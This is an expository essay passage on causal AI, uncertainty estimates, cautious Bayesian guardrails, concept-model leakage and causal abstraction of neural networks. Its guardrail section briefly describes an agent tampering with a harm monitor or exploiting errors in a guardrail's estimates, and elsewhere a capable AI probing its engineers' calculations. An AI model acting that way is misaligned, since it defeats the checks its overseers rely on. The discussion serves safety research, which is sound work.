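People can work with a system that is sometimes wrong if they know how far to trust each forecast. In the hospital example, the causal model estimates the benefit of treatment at 15 points. That estimate could be wrong for four reasons, and data from more patients would help with only some of them.

| Source of doubt | Situation in the hospital | What an analyst can report | Would more patients help? |
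|---|---|---|---|
| Limited data | The graph is right and severity is in the records | +9 to +21 points | Yes |
| Unknown graph | Severity or treatment may come first | An average of +12.3, if the graphs have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | Only if the graphs imply different data |
| An effect the data cannot settle | Severity is missing from the records | −56 to +44 points | No |
| A cause nobody thought of | Frailty influenced the doctors | No number | No |

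### Sampling error

If severity really is the only confounder, the remaining doubt comes from chance, because another 1,000 patients would have had slightly different recovery rates. For a rate p among n patients, the variance due to chance is p(1 − p) / n. The benefit is the average of a 20-point gain among severe patients and a 10-point gain among mild ones, so its standard error is:

½ × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 100 + 0.9 × 0.1 / 100 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 400) ≈ 0.032

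A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 9 to 21 points. Just over half of the variance comes from the 100 severe patients who went untreated, so data on more patients like them would narrow the interval most. With 100 times as many patients of every kind, the interval would run from 14.4 to 15.6 points.

### Probabilities for graphs

Suppose the hospital gives the severity-first graph a probability of 0.9 and the treatment-first graph 0.1. The effect averaged over the two graphs is 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 12 = 12.3 points. This average does not show the 10% chance that the treatment lowers the recovery rate. The two graphs fit any number of records equally well, so their probabilities come entirely from the prior.

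The hospital may not need exact weights. If p is the probability that the severity-first graph is correct, the average effect is 27p − 12 points, which is positive whenever p is above about 0.44. Doctors who put p at 0.6 and 0.9 would both recommend treatment, but a doctor who put it at 0.4 would not, and the hospital could not show from its records that she was wrong.

An analyst can also calculate a posterior, the probability of each possible graph given the data. The complexity-adjusted score from the graph search can be used to estimate it roughly. Connecting treatment and recovery raised the score by almost 3 points, which makes a graph with that connection about 16 times as probable as the same graph without it. If all 25 possible graphs of three variables start out equally probable, the six that connect every pair of variables together have about 97% of the posterior probability, or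 about 16% each.

So the data give strong evidence that the connection exists, but none about the directions. Three of the six graphs have recovery influencing treatment, and a fourth has it influencing severity. Anyone who knows that recovery comes last can rule out these four, which leaves the two graphs the hospital started with.

With more variables, there are too many graphs to list, so researchers approximate the posterior by sampling. Tristan Deleu and colleagues did this in 2022 with generative flow networks. Researchers can still compute the exact posterior for five variables, which have 29,281 possible graphs, and the approximation was close to it. Bengio and colleagues call the remaining error "computational uncertainty" because more computing power reduces it.

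Even a good approximation of the posterior can give poorly calibrated probabilities. Probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the arrows with a probability of 90% are real. An exact posterior is calibrated on average when the real graphs occur as often as the prior assumes. Researchers can ensure this in a simulation, but not in real data such as hospital records. Some discovery methods score much lower on real tables than on simulated ones, which is a reason to distrust probabilities that researchers have checked only on simulated tables.

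### Bounds without severity

Suppose the hospital never recorded severity. It recorded only that 290 of the 500 treated patients and 350 of the 500 untreated patients recovered. The economist Charles Manski showed how to find what such data imply without assuming anything about how doctors chose whom to treat.

If the hospital had treated everyone, the 290 treated patients who recovered would still have recovered. Nobody knows how many of the 500 untreated patients would have recovered with treatment, so the total could be anywhere from 290 to 790. By the same reasoning, between 350 and 850 patients would have recovered if the hospital had treated nobody.

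| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery if everyone is treated | 29% | 79% |
| Recovery if nobody is treated | 35% | 85% |
| Effect of treatment, in points | 29 − 85 = −56 | 79 − 35 = +44 |

For a yes-or-no treatment and a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero. Before seeing any data, the hospital would know only that the effect lies between −100 and +100 points. The data halve that range because they show one of each patient's two possible outcomes.

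Adding patients makes the ends of the range more precise but does not narrow it. Sampling error moves each end by about 3 points in either direction with 1,000 patients and by about 0.3 with 100,000. Even the larger hospital's data would allow any effect from −56 to +44.

Such a wide range is useless for choosing a treatment, but it shows how much of the 15-point estimate depended on recording severity and assuming that nothing else mattered. The 29% to 71% chance that treatment would have saved one particular patient is the same kind of bound, and it remains even when the causal graph is known.

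### Narrowing the range with an assumption

A sensitivity analysis adds an assumption about what is missing and calculates how the range changes. Let q<sub>1</sub> be the percentage of the untreated patients who would have recovered with treatment, and q<sub>0</sub> the percentage of the treated patients who would have recovered without it. The effect in points is:

½ (58 + q<sub>1</sub>) − ½ (70 + q<sub>0</sub>)

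If the two groups were alike, q<sub>1</sub> would be 58 and q<sub>0</sub> would be 70, and the effect would be the raw difference of −12. If instead the groups' recovery rates under the same care would differ by at most d points, the effect lies between −12 − d and −12 + d.

| Assumption | Range of effects, in points |
|---|---|
| None | −56 to +44 |
| The treatment never prevents a recovery | 0 to +44 |
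| Doctors treated patients who would do worse under either kind of care | −12 to +44 |
| The groups differ by at most 30 points | −42 to +18 |
| The groups differ by at most 30 points, and doctors treated those who would do worse | −12 to +18 |
| The groups differ by at most 10 points | −22 to −2 |

A doctor can dispute each of these lines. The treatment appears harmful as long as d is below 12, so the doctor can ask whether the patients differed by more than that. In the full records they did, by 24 points under treatment and 30 without it. Most treated patients were severely ill. An analyst who had assumed a difference of at most 10 would have reported a definite harm and missed the true effect of +15.

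This kind of reasoning helped in the dispute over whether smoking causes lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, but some statisticians suspected that a hidden trait caused both the habit and the disease. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues pointed out that such a trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the whole difference. Nobody knew of a trait like that. The argument required only a judgement about how strong an unknown confounder could plausibly be, not a complete causal graph.

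### Intervals for a single patient

Conformal prediction puts an interval around a single forecast. Suppose a network predicts how many days treated patients will stay in hospital. Engineers keep 99 treated patients out of the training data, measure the network's error on each and sort the errors by size. If the 90th smallest is four days, an interval of four days either side of the prediction has at least a 90% chance of containing the next treated patient's stay. The network can be opaque or even inaccurate, since larger errors widen the interval. The main condition is that the new patient comes from the same population as the 99.

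That condition fails for a counterfactual question, such as how long an untreated patient would have stayed if she had been treated. Treated patients are mostly severe cases and untreated patients mostly mild ones. Suppose the four-day interval works for 95% of severe patients and 70% of mild ones:

- Among treated patients, it works for 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%.
- Among untreated patients, had they been treated, it would work for 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%.

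The statisticians Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès adapted the method in 2021 by weighting the errors. Here each severe treated patient would count for a quarter and each mild one for four, so that the treated patients resemble the untreated. The engineers would then widen the interval until it again covered 90% of the weighted errors, say to six days either side of the prediction. If the untreated patient stayed 12 days and the network predicts 9 days with treatment, the interval runs from 3 to 15 days. Treatment would then have made her stay between nine days shorter and three days longer.

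In Lei and Candès's simulations, intervals from existing methods contained the true value much less often than intended, even in simple cases, while intervals from their own method did so at the intended rate. In a randomised trial, researchers know the chance of treatment, so the method's guarantee is exact. With ordinary records, they have to estimate that chance and assume that they have recorded every confounder.

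If the hospital had not recorded severity, the engineers could not have calculated the weights. Their 90% intervals would have contained the true length of stay for only 75% of patients, and they could not have detected the error from the records, because nobody observes how long an untreated patient would have stayed under treatment. Later versions of the method widen the interval according to an assumed limit on hidden confounding, as in a sensitivity analysis. Even when the 90% figure is correct, it is an average over patients, so it may be too high for one group and too low for another.

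### Networks trained on simulated causes

Two systems from 2025, Do-PFN and CausalPFN, take a table of records and estimate effects directly. Their developers trained them roughly as follows:

1. A program invents a structural causal model at random.
2. It uses the model to generate a table of ordinary records.
3. It also simulates interventions in the same model, so the true effect is known.
4. The network sees the table and learns to predict the result of the interventions, with a probability for each possible value.

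After training on many invented worlds, the network can process a real table without further training. If it learned perfectly, its answer would be the Bayesian posterior, with the simulation program as the prior. For example, if the program produced severity-first worlds nine times as often as equally well-fitting treatment-first ones, the network's average effect for the hospital would be 12.3 points. A doctor could dispute the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 if they were written down, but they are implicit in the code that generated the training data. She also gets no graph, so the system is still opaque to her even though its estimate is causal.

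Do-PFN's training worlds cover many causal structures, and the user does not need to supply a graph. CausalPFN's training worlds contain no hidden confounders. Given the hospital's table without severity, a perfect version of CausalPFN would estimate an effect of about −12 points, with an interval of roughly −18 to −6. The true effect of +15 is far outside that interval.

CausalPFN reports calibrated uncertainty estimates and better average accuracy than established methods on standard benchmarks. Do-PFN reports accurate estimates, mainly in synthetic case studies. These results are promising, but researchers can check an uncertainty interval only when they know the true effect, usually because they simulated at least the outcomes. Calibration in such tests is weak evidence of calibration on data from a hospital where doctors chose treatments using information they did not record.

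### Uncertainty without a causal model

Ordinary neural networks can also estimate their uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, such as a coin toss, and epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model. More observations usually reduce epistemic uncertainty but do not remove aleatoric uncertainty.

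A common way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks and compare their predictions using entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' average prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of the entropies of their individual predictions, and the rest is epistemic.

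| Chance of recovery, two networks | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 10% and 90% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The average prediction is 50% in both rows, but the two predictions in the second row differ, so a doctor would have reason to collect more data before relying on either.

Suppose engineers train many networks on the hospital's records without severity. With enough patients, the networks would all predict recovery for about 58% of treated patients and 70% of untreated ones. They would agree almost perfectly, so the epistemic uncertainty would be close to zero. That is correct for forecasting recovery if doctors keep assigning treatment as they do now. But someone who subtracted one prediction from the other to decide whom to treat would get an effect of −12 points that looked reliable, although the data are consistent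 with any effect from −56 to +44. Training more networks would not help, because none of them predicts the effect of treatment.

Sokol and colleagues point out that adding a feature can reduce aleatoric uncertainty when adding observations cannot. Recording severity would do this here, splitting the 58% into 50% for severe patients and 90% for mild ones. It would also let the hospital estimate the effect of treatment. However, only the causal graph gives a reason to choose severity over another feature that predicts recovery equally well.

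They also stress that uncertainty estimates always depend on assumptions. A model that can draw only straight boundaries between two classes may give a very confident prediction for a point far from all the data, while a more flexible model fitted to the same data gives an uncertain one. The more restrictive model reports less uncertainty because it allows fewer possibilities. Leaving an arrow out of a causal graph has the same effect, because it excludes a possibility from the analysis.

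### When every candidate is wrong

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where nobody can assign them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that world models should handle both. A confounder that is suspected but unrecorded falls in between, because an analyst can at least calculate bounds. A cause that nobody has thought of is harder to handle, since none of the theories being considered includes it.

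Bayesian averaging does not help when the true theory is missing. If the records are independent draws from the same population, all the probability shifts towards the theories closest to the truth as the data grow. Suppose the doctors also considered frailty, which reduces the true benefit of treatment to 5 points. With 1,000 patients, the interval of 9 to 21 points misses the truth by 4 points. With 100,000, the analyst is much more confident, but the interval of 14.4 to 15.6 points misses the truth by more than 9.

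Bayes' rule can only move probability between the models already on the list, so one answer is to keep adding new models. Murphy's program does this whenever its predictions are too inaccurate. It may also drop weak models to save computing time, at the risk of discarding one that would have been useful later.

This works well for a program that runs its own experiments, because leaving out a cause will probably make a prediction fail eventually. With passively collected records, that might never happen. A model that leaves out frailty could predict recovery perfectly under the doctors' current habits and still be wrong about what would happen if those habits changed. Its accurate predictions would give nobody a reason to look for another theory.

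Adding a theory to the list also changes the probabilities already assigned. Suppose someone does suggest frailty, and the new theory, with its 5-point benefit, is five-ninths as probable as the severity-first theory. The three probabilities become 60%, 7% and 33%, and the average effect falls from 12.3 to 9.9 points with no new patient data. The original 90% was a probability only among the theories listed at the time. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the Scientist AI paper that it is an open question whether Bayesian methods depend too much on the choice of theories.

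### Cautious bounds

Another answer is to act on the most pessimistic plausible theory instead of the average. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory of the world. A majority may outvote that member when they correctly predict harm. If the committee instead always adopts its most pessimistic member's estimate, the true probability of harm can never exceed it.

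To avoid giving absurd theories a veto, the researchers rank theories by their posterior probability. They keep a theory if it has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The guardrail uses the highest probability of harm among those that remain. If the true theory has prior probability P\*, and δ is the chance of failure that people will accept, the guarantee is:

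If α < δ · P\*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the guardrail's estimate.

The proof holds even if several theories imply the same data. This matters for the hospital's two graphs and for a problem the researchers raise. One theory might define harm as what actually happens, and another as what the monitoring system records. The two theories agree until somebody tampers with the monitor, so earlier data cannot show which is right. With a small enough α, the guardrail would probably keep both theories, and could block the first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harmful.

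The guarantee fails if the true theory is not on the list, because P\* is then zero. When P\* is small, α must also be very small, so extremely improbable theories can block an action. For example, if the true theory has a prior probability of one in a million and the accepted failure rate is 5%, α has to be below 0.00000005.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever had a list of ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined how much each feature added to the reward. All 1,024 possible hidden lists were equally probable at the start. If a single reward exceeded a limit, the machine exploded and the game ended. This rule imitates a conflict between profit and safety. Each game lasted at most 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each guardrail.

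| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Cautious, α near 0 | Blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward |
| Cautious, α near 1 | Rarely blocked anything, so explosions were frequent |
| Cautious, α in between | Similar to averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Average over theories | No explosions at strict thresholds, frequent ones at loose thresholds |
| Given the true theory | Almost no explosions at strict thresholds, many at a threshold of 10% |

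With high values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The last row shows that even a perfect estimate does not prevent disaster if people set the threshold to accept a 10% risk on every turn, because the chance of at least one explosion over 25 turns is 1 − 0.9<sup>25</sup>, or about 93%.

The cautious guardrail had no clear advantage over simple averaging at the settings where the agent could still achieve something. The test was also favourable because the true theory was always among the 1,024 candidates. It measured how much caution reduces what the agent achieves when data are limited, but not what happens when a cause is missing from every candidate.

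In the hospital, caution can also rule out both options. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, any α up to 0.1 keeps both graphs. In the worst case, treating everyone instead of nobody then loses 12 points, and treating nobody instead of everyone loses 15. A guardrail that blocked any choice with a worst-case loss above 10 points would block both, although the hospital has to choose one.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among the unsolved problems and suggest that an agent could learn from a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. They also need a fast way to find the most pessimistic plausible theory, and a way to correct for errors in the network's estimates, because an agent might learn to exploit those errors.

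*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes reporting a range for the probability of harm and basing the decision on its upper end. The system could then go ahead, abstain or defer the decision. This method would fit the layer that Bengio and colleagues place between LawZero's Predictor and its users. A doctor would learn more from a range of 0.1% to 40% than from an average of 2%, but she would still have to decide, and the range would not account for theories nobody had proposed.

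### The distance to precise risk figures

Engineers in other fields work with very small probabilities of disaster. Bengio and colleagues mention that aviation keeps the probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. Testing alone could not establish such a figure. If a system fails at random at a constant rate, it would have to run for about three billion hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per billion hours. For a single aircraft, that is more than 340,000 years.

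Engineers can estimate very low failure rates by combining tests with a model of how the parts fail. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of two redundant components that each fail once in n uses. If the failures are independent, both components fail together once in n² uses, or once in a million if n = 1,000. But a common cause of failure can make this estimate far too low. If fog blinds both a car's camera and its laser sensor, the two may fail together almost as often as either fails alone. The estimate therefore depends on the causal assumption that the components share no important cause of failure.

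They also describe how theory made bridges safer. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a better understanding of engineering later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. They hope mathematical models could do something similar for AI. However, a capable AI agent, unlike a bridge, might look for weaknesses in its engineers' calculations.

Bengio and colleagues admit that precise risk figures like those used in aviation are still far off for AI. They describe the likelihood of a catastrophic loss of control as "very difficult to ascertain", and cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from superhuman AI above 10%. Those answers are opinions, since there is no record of past cases from which to calculate a rate. Bengio and colleagues therefore appeal to the precautionary principle of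 taking care when a possible harm is extreme and its probability unknown. Their guardrail would still need a numerical threshold, and a limit of one in a billion would mean little if the risk estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

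## Whether a built-in causal model is easier to understand than a trained network

A doctor who knows how far to trust a risk estimate may still not know how the system arrived at it. Proponents of causal AI expect a built-in causal model to make this clear. Binkyte and colleagues think causality and explainability go together naturally, because explanations are about interventions and counterfactuals. *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) presents a theorem that the true structural causal model is necessary and sufficient for answering the main questions people ask about an AI system. Much of this follows from Karimi's definitions, since he counts an answer as accurate only if it matches what the true model predicts. The theorem also leaves open whether a person could use such a model, and Karimi writes that tracking billions of small parts is beyond human comprehension.

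Other researchers leave the trained network as it is and work out by experiment what it computes.

### What stays opaque in a built-in model

In an explicit causal system, the hardest part to check is the encoder, which turns scans or text into named variables. If recovery depends only on severity and treatment, an engineer can check the recovery mechanism by trying all four combinations of their values, even if the mechanism is a neural network. The encoder can't be checked this way because there are far too many possible scans to try.

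A large graph can also be hard to follow when every arrow is clear. Suppose each direct effect is a simple multiple, as in the example where weight affected a risk score both directly and through blood pressure. The total effect of one variable on another is then the sum of its effects along every path between them. If every variable influences all the later ones, there are 2<sup>n−2</sup> paths from the first of n variables to the last, which is two paths for three variables, 256 for 10 and 262,144 for 20.

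Real graphs are usually sparser. The simulated wildfire system mentioned earlier has 20 variables but only 26 arrows, so it fits on a page. In a denser graph, a computer could add up the paths, but a doctor who read only the total would again be relying on a calculation she could not follow. She could still check any single arrow against medical knowledge. Large graphs are therefore more useful to people who want to dispute one assumption at a time than to people who want to predict what the whole system will do.

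### Variables that carry more than their names

Both the encoder and the graph become harder to interpret if a variable contains something other than what its name suggests. Researchers have studied this problem, called leakage, mainly in concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then compute the answer from them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reported that these models made about as few errors as ordinary networks. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) applied post-hoc explanation methods, which readable concepts were supposed to make unnecessary, and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

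*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) shows how leakage works with an experiment on handwritten digits. The task was to say whether a digit was odd or even, and the only two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". The researchers removed every four and five from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". A system that used only those concepts would have to guess and would be right 50% of the time, but the actual system was right 69% of the time.

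The researchers had trained the concept network first, without any information about the odd-or-even task, so nothing in its training pushed it to encode the answer. The extra information came from its degrees of confidence. For example, it might give a nine a 3% chance of being a four and a zero a 0.1% chance. A person would read both as "no", but a second network can learn to use the difference. In the experiment, the values for "is a four" roughly preserved the order of the images along the direction in which they varied most. An image's position along that direction was enough by itself to tell odd from even 86% of the time.

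Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. If those two are both positive, the answer is "yes", and if neither is positive, the answer is "no". If only one is positive, the answer depends on the missing number.

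The researchers measured how often a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, with ties counting as half. A model given only the two concepts could not separate the cases where one number was positive and the other was not. Half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases are of this kind, so a quarter of the comparisons would be ties. The best possible score for such a model is therefore 1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875, and an ordinary network given the true concepts scored exactly that. The concept model scored 0.999 because its values for the two concepts contained hidden information about the third number.

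This makes the system harder for people to correct. If 0.93 and 0.97 both mean "positive" but also encode the missing number, a user who sets the value to 1 erases the number. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that corrections can then make a system less accurate. It defines leakage as the accuracy beyond what the true concepts allow. In the digit experiment, that is 69 − 50 = 19 percentage points.

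The same can happen in a causal graph. Suppose the exact value of "severity" also reveals which scanner took the image. The recovery mechanism could then depend on the scanner, although the graph has no arrow from scanner to recovery. A doctor who checked every arrow against medical knowledge would find nothing wrong.

The obvious remedies have not fully worked. Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model a spare variable for the missing concept, but the variable did not reliably represent it. Making the concepts uncorrelated did not remove the leakage either. Restricting each concept to yes or no should help, but even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts carried more information about the digits than the researchers expected. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes the problem to the design, because a component can predict its concept well and still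 encode other information.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that some leakage is useful because concept lists are nearly always incomplete in practice. A system without the concept "scales", for example, will have trouble recognising reptiles. In his tests on bird photographs, performance fell more in models that limited leakage when he gave them fewer concepts. He thinks leakage can be harmless if developers also train the model to answer well when every concept has its correct value. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) agrees that incomplete lists make leakage more likely. But training for complete corrections may not protect a user who corrects only one concept out of six.

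Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that users of a leaking model cannot fully reconstruct its reasoning, but replies that an incomplete list of concepts cannot fully explain a prediction even without leakage. That reply is unconvincing as a defence against opacity. A missing concept makes a model without leakage less accurate, but the listed concepts still account for the answer it gave, which may not be true of a leaking model. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) similarly argues that a model's reasoning becomes obscure to the people overseeing it in proportion to how much leaks.

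### Whether readable concepts help people

The largest test with people is in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026). Across two studies, 705 participants decided whether emails were fraudulent or which of two species a sparrow belonged to. Each person classified ten items, and the model's answer was right for eight of them. Each task used only six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds, partly because earlier work suggested that people find long lists impractical.

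| Help from the model | Correct, emails | Correct, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and the concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Participants who saw the concepts scored only two to four points higher than those who saw the answer alone, a difference that could be due to chance. They also did little better than the model, which scored 80% on its own. The concepts helped most clearly in the email study, when the model was wrong. Participants who saw only its answer judged 55% of those emails correctly, while those who also saw the concepts but could not change them judged 68% correctly. This result matters more than the small overall gain because catching a system's mistakes is one of the main reasons for wanting to understand it.

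People mostly changed concepts that needed changing, but not often enough. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. In each study, about a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the answer alone. The remaining participants may have been more motivated, although the same exclusion made no difference in the email study.

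Participants who changed concepts were less inclined to agree that the system could outperform a human novice. Bogani and colleagues describe this as a possible loss of trust. That loss may be warranted, since the model was wrong about one item in five.

This is evidence about named concepts, not causal graphs, because the model combined its six concepts in a simple formula with no arrows between them. The researchers also did not ask people to predict what the model would do. They cite earlier studies in which concept explanations helped people predict a model's outputs, but few studies measured whether people made better decisions. Two that did had only 15 and 13 participants per condition.

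### A trained network as a causal system

An engineer studying a trained network has advantages that the hospital lacked. The network computes each neuron's value from earlier ones by a known formula, so it is already a structural causal model. It has no unrecorded confounders, and the engineer can set any neuron to any value and run the same case again. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes networks as "completely closed and controlled systems". But the full causal model is far too large to read.

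Geiger and colleagues look for a causal abstraction, a much smaller causal model whose variables correspond to parts of the network. The smaller model is a hypothesis about the algorithm the network uses. If it is right, changing a part of the network should have the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding variable in the smaller model.

Their example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The proposed algorithm first computes S = x + y and then adds z. The researchers suspect that a particular group of neurons holds S, and test this with an interchange intervention:

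1. They run the network on 1, 2 and 3. The output is 6.
2. They run it on 4, 5 and 6, and save the values of the chosen neurons. The output is 15.
3. They run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but replace the values of those neurons with the saved ones.
4. They compare the result with the algorithm's prediction. The saved S is 4 + 5 = 9 and z is still 3, so the output should be 12.

An output of 12 supports the hypothesis but does not prove it. The neurons could hold y + z instead, since 1 + (5 + 6) is also 12. Saving the values from a run on 4, 6 and 9 would distinguish the two possibilities.

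| What the neurons hold | Output with values from 4, 5, 6 | Output with values from 4, 6, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| x alone | 9 | 9 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |

If each number can be anything from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs to test. Researchers usually test a sample and report the share of swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree.

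This is stronger evidence than a probe provides. A probe is a separate model trained to read a quantity from the neurons, and it can find information that the network never uses. A swap can also reveal leakage. If the neurons for S also carried z, and later parts of the network used it, the swap would bring in the wrong z and the output would not be 12.

The information may not be stored in separate neurons, however. For example, one neuron might hold S + z and another S − z. Their values are 6 and 0 for the input 1, 2, 3, and 15 and 3 for the input 4, 5, 6. Copying either neuron alone would change both S and z. But half the sum of the two neurons is S and half their difference is z, so a researcher can combine the S of 9 from the second input with the z of 3 from the first. This sets the neurons to 12 and 6, and if the network outputs S + z, the result is 12, as predicted. *Finding Alignments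 Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) automates the search for such combinations, but only among rotations of the neurons' values. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a general theory of both kinds of swap.

### How well the algorithms fit

Geiger and colleagues tried their method on language networks trained to determine whether one sentence followed from another, using sentences that combined words such as "every", "some" and "not" in complicated ways. A network based on BERT, an early language model, was right 88% of the time, compared with 46% for a simpler design. Swaps showed that the BERT network partly followed the logical steps the researchers had used to label the sentences, while the simpler one did not.

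Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers without errors. The model kept the three numbers separate up to the fourth layer and had added them all by the eleventh. Between those layers, the explanation that fitted best was that it had added the first two numbers, but no such explanation fitted completely. The model seemed to represent different sums for different inputs.

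Pîslar and colleagues therefore allow a different algorithm for each group of inputs and leave some inputs unexplained. The more inputs they try to explain, the less accurately the combined algorithms match the network. One algorithm did match the network perfectly at every layer, but that was because it went from the three numbers to their sum in a single step, which gives no information about how the network adds.

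### Training a network to match a causal model

Developers can also start with a causal model and train a network to behave like it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) calls this interchange intervention training. In the addition example, the developers would choose which neurons should hold x + y and make swaps during training. If the output after the swap above was 14 instead of 12, training would adjust the weights to reduce the error. The network would learn to give the right answers and to reach them through the chosen intermediate step.

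*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses the method for patients with type 1 diabetes. It explains that if the error on swaps falls to zero, the causal model is guaranteed to be an abstraction of the network. In practice the error rarely reaches zero, and developers can measure it only on the swaps they try. They also have to supply the causal model and decide which neurons correspond to each variable, and different choices can give different results.

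Training on swaps reduces opacity better than an ordinary concept bottleneck does. In a network trained to predict "severity", that variable can still carry other information, but training on swaps penalises the network whenever that information affects the output. However, the network would also reproduce any error in the causal model.

### The objection that any algorithm can fit

A match between an algorithm and a network may be less informative than it looks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that researchers can match almost any network to almost any algorithm for the same task if they place no limits on the mapping between the network's neurons and the algorithm's variables.

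The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that no layer loses information about the input, that each layer can still lead to every possible output, that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers, and that the network solves the task. Because the neurons still identify the input, a sufficiently complicated mapping can recover the input, run the proposed algorithm itself, and set the neurons to values that produce the algorithm's answer. Researchers would then be attributing to the network a computation that the mapping performs.

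The researchers also tested this on the Pythia language models. In a typical problem, Anna and Ben are at a party, Ben gives a drink to someone, and the model has to name Anna as the recipient. The proposed algorithm first checks the order of the names and then chooses one. With a flexible mapping, this algorithm perfectly matched models with random weights, which had learned nothing. It could also match the two smallest trained models, which never learned to solve the problem.

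The theorem proves only that a suitable mapping exists, not that researchers could find it from limited data or that it would work on new cases. Sutter and colleagues say this themselves and call the mapping in their proof a form of extreme overfitting. But they measured their experimental matches on examples held out of training, so overfitting does not fully explain those matches.

A better reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as the rotations described above. In the largest Pythia model, these came close to a perfect match only after full training, which suggests that they detect something the model has learned. But there is growing evidence that networks store some information in more complicated ways, which simple mappings would miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Researchers never settled the same question for probes, though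 they developed partial safeguards, such as checking how much a probe could memorise. For swaps, a sensible minimum is to test the same kind of mapping on an untrained copy of the network. If the match is just as good there, it is not evidence of anything the network learned in training.

Leakage has a similar cause. In the digit experiment, a flexible network extracted "odd" or "even" from values that were supposed to mean only "is a four" and "is a five". In both cases, the more powerful the method for reading a variable, the more it can extract beyond what the variable's name describes.

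The evidence also comes from small models. The largest in the Pythia experiments had 410 million parameters, and GPT-2 small dates from 2019. None of these experiments measures how much of a frontier model's behaviour a readable algorithm could explain, and we can't estimate that from their results on simple addition. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says the aim for large language models is approximate abstraction, which allows for some mismatch. Researchers also need an algorithm to test. They could easily list the ways of adding three numbers, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways a chatbot might decide what to tell a patient about a drug.

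### What a fair comparison would measure

A built-in model is easier to understand when a task has a few variables that people can name and observe. A doctor can correct "severity" without training in AI research, and an engineer can block a named path and know in advance what will happen to it. Swaps suit systems that already exist or that cover a subject too broad for anyone to draw as a graph. Researchers can also use them to trace the computation inside an encoder, which a causal graph of the patient leaves out.

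Even a perfect account of a trained network's computation would not show whether the network's assumptions about the world are true. People can read and dispute the assumptions in a built-in causal model, but only swaps or similar tests can show whether its variables represent what their names suggest. Engineers could run those tests on built-in models as well as trained networks.

Comparing the two approaches fairly would require two systems with similar accuracy on the same task. Some doctors would get the built-in graph, some would get an algorithm extracted from the trained network, and others would see only examples of past inputs and outputs. All the doctors would predict each system's answers for new patients, including patients from another hospital, and say how the answer would change if one fact were different. They would also try to find and correct a fault the researchers had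 planted.

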